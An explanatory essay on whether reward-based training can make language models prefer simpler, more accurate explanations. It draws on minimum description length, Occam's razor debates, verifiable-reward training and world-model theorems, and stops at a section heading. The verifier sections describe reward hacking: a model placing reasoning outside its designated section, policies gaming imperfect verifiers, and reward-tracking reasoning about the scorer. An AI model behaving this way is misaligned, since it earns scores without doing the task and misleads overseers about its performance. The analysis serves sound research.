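# Whether systems trained by reward can learn simpler or more accurate explanations

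## Explanations, simplicity and learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a computer system produces an output, a program or a person scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Engineers have used this method to build programs that play games and, more recently, to improve language models at mathematics and programming. Scientists judge explanations by other standards, such as how well they fit the data, how simple they are and how widely they apply. It is an open question whether reinforcement learning can make a system prefer explanations that are good by these standards, or whether it only teaches the system to produce whatever scores well.

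### What makes an explanation good

An explanation, or hypothesis, is a statement, rule, equation or program from which one can derive both the observed data and predictions about data nobody has seen yet. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives the example of a table listing the heights from which an object was dropped and the times it took to reach the ground. A second-degree polynomial fits the table with small deviations. It counts as an explanation because it also gives times for heights that are not in the table. An explanation in this sense doesn't have to name a cause or be illuminating to a human reader.

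Accuracy is fit to data, but a flexible enough hypothesis can always fit the data at hand. For example, a polynomial of degree *n* − 1 can pass through any *n* points. Grünwald notes that such a curve typically does very badly on a second sample from the same source, because it has fitted the random fluctuations in the first. Statisticians call this overfitting. Researchers usually guard against it by testing the hypothesis on held-out data, which they did not use to construct it.

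Simplicity is economy in the hypothesis itself. Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, point out that some scientists call a model simple when it has few components, such as causes or variables, while others call it simple when it could have fit only a few patterns of data. The two senses usually agree, because each adjustable component makes a model more flexible. Quantum electrodynamics is an exception, since it has many theoretical components and still makes extremely precise predictions.

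Generality is the range of situations in which a hypothesis holds. Accuracy on held-out data doesn't establish it, because those data usually come from the same source as the training data. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares language models that read a whole worked solution with models that see only the current subproblem. If an intermediate result in the whole solution happens to equal the final answer in every training problem, a model can learn to copy it. This rule passes every held-out test of the same kind but fails when the surrounding text changes. In the experiments, the accuracy of models that read everything collapsed on solutions only modestly longer than those in training, while the restricted models stayed accurate.

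### Description length and the coin

The description length of a thing is the number of bits (zeros and ones) needed to write it down in a fixed language. The minimum description length principle, MDL for short, uses this number to weigh simplicity against accuracy. Jorma Rissanen developed it from 1978 onwards. In its basic form it recommends the hypothesis *H* that minimises

L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the number of bits for the hypothesis and L(D|H) the number of bits for the data *D* once the hypothesis is known. If the hypothesis assigns probabilities, L(D|H) equals −log₂ P(D|H). Events that the hypothesis made likely cost few bits, and surprises cost many.

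Suppose someone tosses a coin 1,000 times and gets 900 heads. Under the hypothesis "fair coin", each outcome has probability one half and takes one bit to encode, so the record takes 1,000 bits. Under "90% heads", each head takes only about 0.15 bits and each tail about 3.3, so the 900 heads take 137 bits and the 100 tails take 332, or 469 bits for the data. The description must also include the 90% figure. Grünwald explains that a parameter like this one needs about ½ log₂ *n* bits, because more precision than the sample supports would be wasted. For 1,000 tosses that is about 5 bits, which brings the total to about 474, less than half the length under "fair coin".

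A quite different code gives the same figure. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* describes a series of tosses by giving the number of heads and then its position in a list of all series with that many heads. Here the number of heads takes about 10 bits and the position about 464.

A plain list of the 1,000 results could also serve as the hypothesis. Given the list, the data need no further bits, so the fit is perfect. But the list itself takes 1,000 bits, as many as recording the tosses without noticing any regularity, so it explains nothing about them. It also doesn't predict toss 1,001, whereas the rule "90% heads" does. Encoding another 1,000 tosses of the same coin would take roughly 469 bits with the rule and another 1,000 with the list.

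Minimum description length (MDL) rejects a hypothesis that memorises the data only if the language for describing hypotheses stays fixed as the sample grows. Grünwald shows that a statistician who can choose a new code for each sample size can make MDL select the memorising hypothesis however large the sample.

There is also a formal reason to expect short hypotheses to do well on held-out data. At most 2^*k* hypotheses can be described in *k* bits or fewer, so it is unlikely that a bad one among them fits a large sample by luck. Yang and colleagues state this as an exact bound for data without noise. If a 100-bit rule fits 10,000 random examples, then with 95% confidence it errs on fewer than about 0.8% of new examples from the same source. The bound does not cover examples from other sources, so the copying rule can satisfy it and still fail on those.

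### The dispute over Occam's razor

The preference for simpler hypotheses is called Occam's razor, after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham. Whether it leads to the truth has long been disputed.

One objection is that a hypothesis that is short in one language may be long in another, so ranking hypotheses by length looks like a matter of convention. The standard reply is the invariance theorem: for any two general-purpose programming languages, the shortest programs that print the same data differ in length by at most a constant, whatever the data. Grünwald concedes that this is little help with small samples. Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, adds that the constant can be arbitrarily large, so one can reverse any ranking by choosing a suitable language. He borrows the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour words. "Grue" means green up to some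 date and blue afterwards, and "bleen" means the opposite. An observer who records data in these words would describe constant green as a switch from grue to bleen.

The other objection is that the truth need not be simple. Kelly compares the razor to a broken thermometer because it favors simple hypotheses whatever the facts are. He is also unconvinced by the counting argument, which works for any sufficiently small set of hypotheses, even very long ones, and so doesn't depend on the hypotheses being short.

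Grünwald answers that the razor is a strategy rather than a claim about the world. With few data, a simple model tends to predict better even when the source is complicated, and as data accumulate, MDL selects more complex models. Kelly accepts that simple models can predict better but denies that this is the same as finding the true theory, since on a small sample the true theory may predict worse than an oversimplified one. He instead defends the razor by arguing that someone who prefers the simplest theory compatible with the evidence will change their mind less often on the way to the truth.

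Dubova and colleagues add a complication from recent statistics. A polynomial of degree one thousand can recover a degree-three curve about as well as a degree-three polynomial can, apparently because the fitting procedure implicitly favours smooth solutions. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how a fitted model behaves. In a trained system, a preference for short hypotheses would not by itself amount to good judgement, so accuracy and generality have to be measured separately.

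### How learning from reward works

In reinforcement learning, the system being trained is called a policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability in each situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the output is a response. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes the training as a loop. The procedure draws responses from the policy, a scorer gives each one a number, and the procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable.

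*Sparsity Curse* (2026), a study of models after such training, gives the usual formula for the shift. The expected change in the parameters θ follows

E[ r(x,y) ∇ log p(y|x) ],

where *x* is the prompt, *y* the sampled response, *r* its reward and *p* the probability that the policy gives it. In words, each sampled response receives a push in proportion to its reward. Engineers often subtract a baseline first, for instance the average score. If one response out of four scores 1 and the others 0, the average is ¼, so the successful response gets a push of +¾ and each of the others −¼. The formula contains nothing else about the quality of the response. A correct answer that rests on a general law and a correct answer that rests on a lucky guess get the same weight, unless the scorer tells them apart.

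By contrast, a model that learns to predict data receives an actual text and assigns a probability to each next token (a word or a piece of one). Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. This loss is L(D|H) from the coin example, so a model that gets better at prediction shortens the description of its data, although the loss does not penalize the length of the hypothesis. A policy trained by reward has no text to match, so it learns about the data only as far as the score depends on them.

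The prediction stage produces a base model, which continues a prompt much as text on the internet might. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models complete the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base gives the right name and then continues with senators, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, gives the name and the dates of office and stops. To turn a base model into a model of the second kind, developers fine-tune it on examples of instructions and answers, then train it on human preferences, and then apply reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) where a program can check the result.

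*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". A verifier is the program that checks the output and issues the reward. It may compare a final answer with a key or run code against tests. In the Tülu scheme, a correct answer earns a fixed reward and anything else earns zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) notes that such rewards usually capture only a narrow notion of quality, even on tasks where checking is possible. Comparing an answer with a key, for instance, does not measure how simple the reasoning is.

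Verifiers also sometimes reject correct answers and accept incorrect ones, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies both errors. Accepting incorrect answers matters more here because it allows reward hacking, which means earning the reward in a way that defeats its purpose. As *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) explains, training maximises the probability that the verifier accepts a response, which is the probability of a correct response plus the probability of an accepted error. If training moves a policy from 60% correct responses and 10% accepted errors to 30% and 70%, the objective rises from 0.7 to its maximum of 1, even though the policy is correct half as often.

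*Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) describes a small real case in which a model was rewarded for correct answers in a prescribed format, and its explanations suffered. The model came to give the answer early, without detailed reasoning, or to put its reasoning outside the section reserved for it. A similar failure is possible in the coin example. A verifier that checks only whether a hypothesis reproduces the 1,000 recorded tosses will accept a list of those tosses. An output that passes the verifier without containing the general rule the task asked for is a reward shortcut.

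### Prediction first, reward second

Classical reinforcement learning often starts from a policy with random parameters, so the system's final abilities come from the reward and the design of the learner. Language models are first trained to predict a vast amount of text and then trained by reward, commonly with a penalty for drifting far from the earlier model. Few of the systems that people now argue about are therefore trained by reward alone.

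An experiment by Clay and colleagues shows how much a model's starting point matters. They rewarded models only for producing one particular film quotation. Models that had first been taught the quotation learned quickly. Models in which the researchers had suppressed it never learned, because they never produced the quotation and so never received any reward. Among unaltered models, one that initially produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time succeeded after some 40 steps without progress, and one that began near 0.5% failed, though it was also the smaller of the two. However, the same researchers found that reward can teach behaviour the base model almost never shows if the score gives accurate partial credit.

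They also investigated an earlier finding that even random rewards can raise the mathematics scores of one family of models. They argue that on a narrow set of prompts, where the base model already tends towards the right answer, random rewards mostly reinforce the answers the model samples most often. On a broad set of prompts, random rewards make the model worse. A gain after reward training is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the reward. For example, a language model that proposes a neat law for a table of measurements may have learned to do so from the scientific prose in its pretraining data rather than from the reward.

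### What "prefers better explanations" can mean

In its weakest sense, the phrase means that a system produces good explanations when it is rewarded for them. For example, a system rewarded for every bit that a hypothesis saves in encoding the record of the coin's flips might answer "90% heads". This shows a useful ability, but a simple search program could do the same, and few people would say that the program has a preference.

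A stronger claim is that the system picks the better explanation even when a worse one would get the same reward. If the verifier accepts any rule that makes heads the likelier result, "90% heads" passes, and so does a rule that states the same 90% twice, once for odd-numbered tosses and once for even-numbered ones. If the system regularly gives the shorter rule, the reward on this task cannot explain the choice, but earlier rewards might. In the quotation experiment, for example, Clay and colleagues penalized length to stop the models from rambling, and a model trained that way has already received more reward for being brief.

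The strongest claim is that the system seeks the better explanation even when a different answer would earn more reward. If that were true, the system would answer "90% heads" even when the bare list or "fair coin" would score higher.

The two stronger claims attribute an explanatory preference to the system, meaning a disposition to choose the simpler, more accurate or more general explanation even where reward does not favour it. The system might instead be reward-tracking, which means choosing whichever explanation it expects to be rewarded. Or it might have a trained habit, left by pretraining or past reward, that is directed at neither good explanations nor reward. All three lead to the same answers while good explanations are rewarded. They diverge when the reward changes, but not always immediately. A system with only a habit of brevity would, like one with an explanatory preference,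 keep answering "90% heads" for some time after the scorer began rewarding the list.

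## The arguments for and against reward as a source of explanations

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and two colleagues at the AI company DeepMind (2021) make the broadest case for reward. They propose that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". If they are right, a system will learn to explain things wherever doing so helps it earn reward, without being trained specifically to explain.

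### Knowledge in the service of reward

Silver and colleagues argue that the natural world is so complex that an agent, meaning a system that acts in an environment, cannot succeed there without perception, memory, knowledge and other abilities. They measure success by reward, so an agent that maximises its reward must have these abilities, almost regardless of what the reward is for. They imagine an agent that gets +1 each time it collects a round pebble. To collect as many as possible, it may have to recognise pebbles, learn how waves and tides distribute them, persuade people to help, and eventually start a company.

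Silver and colleagues think that the abilities will appear even when the reward is for something else. This is a stronger claim than saying that rewards can teach skills. An engineer can produce almost any behaviour by rewarding it directly, for instance by rewarding a system each time it names an object correctly.

"Reward is enough" defines knowledge as information inside the agent, for example in the parameters it uses to choose actions or predict observations. Some knowledge has to be innate, because a newborn gazelle has no time to learn about lions. But an agent may live in the Arctic or in Africa, hunt or farm, and face locusts or war. It can't store everything it might need to know for all these lives, so it has to learn from the life it actually leads, and an agent that maximises reward will do so.

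The case for generalisation is similar. A fruit-eating animal comes to a new tree every day, and it may also face an injury, a drought or an invasive species. No situation repeats exactly, so an agent that could only repeat what had worked in identical situations would get little reward.

Neither argument shows that reward can produce explanations. A record of which berries made the animal ill counts as knowledge in this sense, and so does a reflex. The physicist David Deutsch gives an example of generalisation without explanation in *David Deutsch*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. A wolf chasing a rabbit avoids every tree in its path, even though it has never seen that pattern of trees before. Deutsch attributes this to a sophisticated inherited program, which would make the next wolf do the same in the same circumstances. He sees no creativity in this, and he thinks forming explanations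 is a creative activity.

If storage is limited, reward might favour simpler explanations, because an agent that cannot store every case does better with a rule that covers many of them, much as "90% heads" replaces a long list of tosses. But limited storage can also favour narrow knowledge. Silver and colleagues themselves conclude that the agent will acquire detailed and specialised knowledge, so an Arctic agent might learn a great deal about walking on ice and nothing about why water freezes. Later theorems on world models make part of this question precise.

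Suppose the pebble collector has learned how tides work. A better account of tides increases its reward only if it leads to more pebbles, and a simpler account that leads to the same number adds no reward. So even if the hypothesis is true, it supports only the weakest sense in which a system can prefer better explanations, namely that it produces them when they increase its reward.

### Objections to the hypothesis

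In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat calls the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless". He objects that its defenders give no specific evidence and only point out that known solutions are consistent with it.

This is partly fair. If high reward in an environment requires an ability, then by definition any agent that gets high reward has that ability. The substantive claim is a conjecture that powerful learners in rich environments will develop such abilities in practice. Silver and colleagues don't guarantee how much experience this would take, and they allow that learning fails in some artificial environments. A defender can therefore blame any failure on a poor environment or a weak learner. A McGill University lecturer remarks in slides on the paper, also titled *Reward is Enough*, that most environments in reinforcement learning research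 are definitely not rich enough. On that view, most existing experiments cannot test the conjecture.

Some evidence comes from narrow cases. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end of the game. Earlier Go researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems. AlphaZero learned all of them from this one score and discovered new opening sequences. Its evaluation of a position in effect predicts who will win, and it works on positions that are new to the program, so it meets a modest standard of explanation. But the score did not depend on whether the evaluation was simple.

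Another objection is that a system could earn reward without the abilities that Silver and colleagues say it must learn. In their example, a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness must come to understand utensils, remember where they are and even encourage children to make less mess. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, answers that the robot could instead destroy the utensils, the pets and the family. The corresponding failure in the coin task is a list of tosses that passes the verifier. A designer can add constraints to exclude such solutions, but Glukhov points out that part of the intelligence then comes from the designer. The same would be true if a designer had to specify in the reward what makes an explanation good.

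Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that reward can produce knowledge and learning, but object to a reward that is a single number (a scalar). Agents usually have several aims, and designers often combine them by weighting the score for each and adding up the results. Some reasonable compromises can then never get the highest total, whatever the weights. Suppose one hypothesis scores 10 for accuracy and 0 for simplicity, a second scores 4 for each, and a third scores 0 for accuracy and 10 for simplicity. If the weights add up to 1, the balanced hypothesis gets 4, while at least one of the others gets 5 or more.

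A designer who wants the balanced hypothesis can use another formula, such as the lower of the two scores, so this example is an argument against weighted sums but not against single numbers in general. But Vamplew and colleagues note that no single number can represent some preferences. For example, a person might always put accuracy first and use simplicity only to break ties, which no single number can represent, at least if accuracy varies continuously. Minimum description length avoids this problem because one bit saved in describing the hypothesis offsets one extra bit needed to describe the data.

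Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out what a goal must be like for reward to express it. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. The preferences must:

- cover every pair of options, if only with indifference;
- never run in a circle;
- stay the same when someone mixes the same third option, with the same probability, into both sides of a comparison;
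- be continuous, so that if A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

The accuracy-first preference fails the continuity condition. Let A be an accurate and short hypothesis, B an accurate and long one, and C an inaccurate one. A for certain is better than B, but any gamble between A and C with even a small chance of C is worse than B, because it puts accuracy at risk. So no gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B, although continuity requires that one exist.

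Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, which lets the value *u* of a history build up step by step:

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h).

Here *t* is the first step, *h* the rest of the history, *r* the reward and γ a discount between 0 and 1. A preference for better explanations could meet all five conditions, as long as whoever holds it is willing to trade accuracy against simplicity at some rate. A reward could then express the goal, but a system trained on that reward might not acquire it.

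Vamplew and colleagues also doubt that scalar reward can account for generalisation to new tasks. They argue that an agent that has only ever observed its current reward has no basis for adapting when the reward changes. An explanation would be most useful in that situation. If the reward switched from pebbles to shells, a pebble collector that understood tides could still use that knowledge, while one that had learned only which beach yields pebbles at which hour would have to start again.

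### Deutsch's case against a fixed objective

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), Deutsch denies that reward is enough. He also thinks that training to a fixed objective is the wrong way to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a program that can think as people do. He uses "thinking" only for processes that create explanations.

Deutsch begins with the philosopher Karl Popper's account of how knowledge grows, in which people guess explanations, most of them wrong, and then criticise them. He says that Bayesian updating, which adjusts the probabilities of hypotheses in light of evidence, cannot do this because it can only choose among or fine-tune guesses that somebody has already made.

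He then argues that the search for explanations has no fixed target. He agrees with Popper that there is no criterion of truth, or even of probable truth. The aims of an inquiry are themselves ideas, which people create and improve as they go.

His remaining premise is that a fixed target narrows what a program can consider. A chess position has too many continuations for any program to examine them all. According to Deutsch, every improvement in chess programs since Alan Turing's design of 1948 came from confining the program's attention more narrowly to lines likely to reach the goal. Unlike a person, a chess program cannot decide in the middle of a game to play for the most interesting position or to invent a different game, and Deutsch thinks this inability is what enables it to play. He argues that an AGI needs the whole space of ideas, so its designers will have to give up defining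 a testable objective and training the program to meet it.

The first premise is less damaging to reinforcement learning than it looks, because training generates guesses by sampling outputs from the policy. Deutsch could reply that the policy may never sample the right guess, as happened with the suppressed film quotation. Accurate partial credit can help with rare outputs, but it isn't clear how anyone would award it for part of an explanation that nobody has found yet.

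The absence of a criterion of truth doesn't rule out learning explanations from reward either, because a score can be useful without proving anything true. Similarly, a failed prediction is a good reason to criticise a theory, although a successful one doesn't prove it. Suppose researchers reward a system for predicting measurements that nobody has taken yet. The objective is fixed and testable, but it excludes no hypothesis in advance, because any program that outputs predictions can compete, including one built on concepts that nobody has thought of. The chess example hides this possibility because the rules fix the legal moves as well as the goal.

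Deutsch could reply that two explanations with the same predictions earn the same reward, so reward cannot distinguish them. On a small sample, a wrong explanation may even earn more reward, since, as Kelly observed, the true theory can predict worse than an oversimplified one. Somebody also has to choose which measurements are worth predicting, and for Deutsch science begins with seeing a problem.

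Another answer is that the space of ideas may be open at the start of training but close as training proceeds. Because training favours outputs that already succeed, an idea that predicts badly at first may disappear before the system has developed it. In the interview, Deutsch describes a dog that is stuck in a bush and can only shake itself until it gets out, because it has no concept of making things temporarily worse.

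Patel asked Deutsch about programs like AlphaZero, which start from an almost blank network. Deutsch accepted that such learning is possible in chess but not in the economy, where he thinks most value comes from new knowledge. For example, he said no AI short of an AGI could have had the idea that a smartphone would be good to have.

A fixed objective therefore does not rule out ideas by definition. Deutsch may still be right that training a system on one narrows the range of hypotheses it tries in practice, but that claim needs evidence from training.

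### Did evolution reward explanation?

Natural selection looks like a counterexample to Deutsch's view. Its only standard is reproductive success, yet it produced beings who explain things. Silver and colleagues treat reproductive success as one possible reward signal. They suggest that selection accounts for the brain of a human baby, and trial-and-error learning from internal rewards for much of what the adult can do.

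Deutsch agrees that the ability to explain evolved but disputes that selection favoured it for the innovations it produced. If it had, he argues, progress would have been rapid as soon as thinkers existed, because each innovation creates opportunities for more. Instead, almost nothing changed for hundreds of thousands of years. In a typical generation nobody benefited from any progress, so innovation can have exerted little or no selective pressure.

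In his view, preserving culture helped people's genes to spread. A child learning to make fire from an elder has to guess why the elder cuts a groove in a piece of wood and gathers dry kindling, and such guesses are explanations. Selection therefore favoured people who could explain well enough to imitate. Their societies, which relied on reward and punishment to secure cooperation, then suppressed nearly every other use of this ability to explain.

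On Deutsch's own account, selection by a fixed standard did produce people who could create explanations, so his history, even if right, does not show that such selection can't. The ability arose because it served something else, as Silver and colleagues would expect. The history does support the worry that a system could acquire the ability without the disposition to use it. People who were fully able to create explanations hardly used the ability for anything new while they lived under strict reward and punishment.

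The history is also a conjecture. Small populations, for instance, might explain the slow progress. Deutsch grants in a footnote that larger populations speed up progress, but he denies that this was ever the biggest factor and cites ancient Athens. He also doesn't think engineers could safely repeat the process in a virtual environment. He says nobody knows how to do so without causing vast suffering, or how to prevent another static culture from evolving.

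### Altman's question about quantum gravity

On 24 September 2025 Deutsch discussed AGI with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it …* reports that Altman asked him to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, had figured out quantum gravity, the theory physicists still lack that would bring gravity within quantum physics. In this scenario, the model could tell the story of how it did so and why it had decided to work on that problem, but the result still looked like the output of a language model. According to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*, Deutsch's answer to whether this would amount to AGI was "I think it would, yes."

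The story matters to David Deutsch as much as the solution. In remarks reported in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he says that human thinking is primarily about choosing motivations, and that people recognise one another as general intelligences by telling their stories.

Deutsch's answer is consistent with his 2019 essay, in which he supposed that people would recognize an AGI when they saw one but denied that this would help them build it. His answer does open his view to evidence, though, because developers train language models to meet testable objectives. If a model trained this way met Altman's description, Deutsch would have to accept that the method can work or show that something else had made the difference. The model's story would also need checking, because a language model can give a plausible account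 of why it chose a problem even if it didn't choose one.

### Turner: reward as what shapes the system

Silver and colleagues describe the agent as pursuing reward, and Deutsch objects to having a program's decisions "dominated" by it. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, questions their shared assumption in his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argues that reward shapes a system during training, but that this does not mean the trained system pursues reward.

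In the update formula, the reward only scales each change to the parameters. The system need not perceive the reward, and a language model in training typically never receives its score as input. Silver and colleagues, by contrast, define reward as a special observation that the agent receives. The update strengthens whatever computations led to the high-scoring response, and these may have had nothing to do with reward.

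Turner illustrates this with an AI whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a trash can. When the AI earns the reward, its network is processing trash and movements, so training strengthens routines that deal with them. If the AI later learns that the button delivers the reward, that knowledge alone does not lead it to seize the button, because training has never strengthened plans to do so. Turner expected generally intelligent systems to care about reward, but only secondarily.

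Similarly, as Vamplew and colleagues point out, evolution selects animals for reproduction, but they act on hunger, thirst, pain and social attachment, and need not represent reproduction as a goal.

Training by reward could lead a model to prefer short, general explanations. If a model earns rewards on many different problems by searching for short general rules, training strengthens that search, and the model may keep searching for them even where a list of individual cases would score just as well or better.

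Whether this happens depends partly on which answers the verifier can tell apart. A model might answer the coin task with "90% heads" in 80% of attempts and with the list of tosses in the other 20%. If the verifier accepts both, every attempt scores 1 and the average is 1. The procedure subtracts the average from each score, so no attempt gets any push and the model keeps its original mixture. If the verifier tests new tosses and rejects the list, the average is 0.8, so each "90% heads" gets a push of +0.2 and each list a push of −0.8.

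Even with the stricter verifier, the model may arrive at the rule by looking for a regularity, reciting a familiar answer, or working out what the verifier would accept. In the last case, training strengthens reasoning about the verifier and may produce reward-tracking. Turner's argument shows that reward-tracking isn't automatic, but doesn't rule it out. The risk may be greater for language models, because their pretraining text includes descriptions of how developers train and score them.

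### Factual questions behind the dispute

Whether a system needs an explanation to earn high reward may well depend on the environment. Silver and colleagues expect rich environments to demand a wide range of knowledge. But Deutsch's wolf copes with new surroundings without explaining anything, and Glukhov's robot achieves perfect cleanliness by destroying the kitchen's contents.

Whether training against a fixed score narrows the hypotheses a system tries is also a factual question. Deutsch's argument implies that it does. AlphaZero's new openings are evidence that such training can lead to unfamiliar ideas, though only within a game whose rules never change.

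The views also differ on what a trained system does once the better explanation no longer earns the most reward. The kind of agent Silver and colleagues describe, which keeps adapting to maximise its reward, should switch to the list of tosses when the list earns more. Deutsch would expect a program trained to a fixed objective to have no standards of its own to weigh against the score. On Turner's view, the system may keep giving the rule, at least until further training changes it, depending on which computations the earlier rewards strengthened.

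## When earning reward requires an accurate model of the world

Researchers have long disagreed about whether a system needs a world model to act well. A world model is information in a system that can be used to predict the results of actions in its environment. Some programs are designed to learn one and plan with it. Others, known as model-free, learn only which action to take. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that model-free systems could produce all intelligent behaviour, because the world is its own best model.

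People often cite a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby as proof that every good controller of a system must be a model of that system, but a controller that does the same thing in every state can satisfy the theorem. Such a controller contains no information about the world. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism and presents a different theorem, which also quantifies how accurate the model must be.

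### Reading a model off an agent's choices

The environment has a finite number of states. Each action in each state leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities, and the agent can reach any state from any other through some sequence of actions. The agent sees the current state in full, receives a goal, and never acts at random.

A simple goal is to reach a certain state, or take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these sub-goals, and a goal can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth *n* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate δ if its chance of achieving each goal up to depth *n* is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

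Let *p* be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Theorem 1 states that anyone who can observe the agent's choices can compute an estimate *p̂* that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof makes the agent choose between two incompatible goals. In the earlier example, the coin lands heads 90% of the time. Suppose the agent tosses it 100 times. It can press a left button and then try to get at most *k* heads, or press a right button and then try to get more than *k*. For *k* = 89, the left option succeeds about 42% of the time and the right option about 58%. Pressing left would give the agent only 71% of the best possible success rate, so an agent with δ = 0.05 has to press right. For *k* = 90, the chances are 55% and 45%, so it has to press left. An observer who raises *k* step by step and notes where the agent switches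 learns that the coin lands heads about 90% of the time, without tossing it or looking inside the agent.

The general proof replaces the coin toss with an attempt at some action in some state, and heads with arrival in a particular next state. After each attempt, the agent returns to the original state and tries again. The switch comes near the median number of successes, though it can be further from the median when the failure rate is higher. Each attempt takes two sub-goals and the opening move takes one, so a goal with 100 attempts has a depth of 201.

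For a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.10 at depth 51 and about 0.05 at depth 201. Halving the error takes four times as many attempts. These are worst cases, and the estimate is often better. With 100 tosses of a fair coin, for instance, the agent must switch at exactly *k* = 50. Greater depth can also offset a high failure rate. Even an agent that achieves only a twentieth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 4,001 reveals the probability to within 0.05.

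The theorem is weaker for rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, the error bound at depth 201 is about 0.003, three times that probability. An agent can therefore meet the condition while treating the event as impossible, which would matter if the best explanation of some data depended on a rare event.

Theorem 2 deals with agents that are optimal only for goals they must reach immediately after their first action. Their choices may reveal nothing about the probabilities. In an environment where all actions have the same effect, for example, every choice is optimal for every immediate goal whatever the probabilities are, so the choices rule out no value between 0 and 1. Similarly, someone who bets only on the next toss of a coin should say "heads" whether it lands heads 51% or 99% of the time. The longer goals in Theorem 1 make it possible to measure how likely an outcome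 is, and not only to tell which outcome is likelier.

### What the experiment tested

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount, and then gave them goals of increasing depth. The average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.171 with the least experience and the shallowest goals to 0.031 with the most experience and goals of depth 200 or more. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to any of them, but the procedure still recovered accurate models from agents that did well on average.

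Experience reduced the error more than depth did. For agents with 500 steps of experience, the error fell only from 0.171 to 0.155 as the depth rose from 10 to 600. These agents had an average of about five observations of each combination of state and action, so their own estimates were probably poor, which would limit what the procedure could recover at any depth. Agents with 10,000 steps had about 100 observations per combination. An estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations is typically off by about 0.03, so the procedure may have recovered nearly everything these agents had learned.

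However, the agents were designed to build an explicit world model from experience and plan with it. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover an existing model, but not that training by reward produces one. Theorem 1 does not show that training produces a model either, because it starts from an agent that already succeeds at many long goals. Richens and colleagues conclude that training such an agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world.

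### Randomness, hidden states and average performance

The original proof doesn't cover language models well, since they sample their outputs at random and see only part of any situation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that randomize their actions, provided that their failure rate is below one half. An agent that chose blindly between the two buttons would always get at least half of the best possible success rate, so under a looser limit an agent could qualify even if its choices revealed nothing about the world.

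Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise. One can ask the agent to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. Suppose an optimal agent prefers trying for 21 heads in a row to trying for a single tail, but prefers the single tail to 22 heads. The coin must then land heads between about 89.7% and 90.1% of the time. With goals of this kind, the error shrinks roughly as (log *n*)/*n*, faster than in the original theorem.

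The extension to hidden states is less impressive than it sounds. It holds even when all states look the same to the agent, which Cifuentes calls counterintuitive. This is possible because the goals refer to the real states, so the agent can achieve one without noticing. The goals also have no time limit, so after its opening choice the agent does as well by moving at random as by any other strategy. It only needs to compare two probabilities correctly at the start. If the goals refer to the agent's observations instead, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world. Most rewards for explaining data would be of this kind, because the verifier can check only against observations.

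*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes another condition, that the agent must do well at every goal. The agent needs only a small average regret, where regret is its shortfall from the best possible success rate, as a percentage of that rate. The tests are bets on whether an event will follow a given series of actions. If an event has a 90% chance and the agent bets against it, its success rate is 10% instead of 90%, a regret of 89%. An agent with an average regret of 5% can therefore make bets this bad or worse in at most about 5.6% of cases.

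When parts of the state are hidden, such bets show which outcome the agent treats as more likely but not the exact probabilities. Recovering those requires letting the agent choose between a bet on the event and a lottery with a known chance of winning, over many different chances. Nayebi also proves that if two histories call for opposite and confident bets, an agent that remembers them as the same must get at least one wrong. Nayebi notes, however, that the agent has no reason to distinguish the histories if no goal depends on the difference.

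### Changes in the environment and causal knowledge

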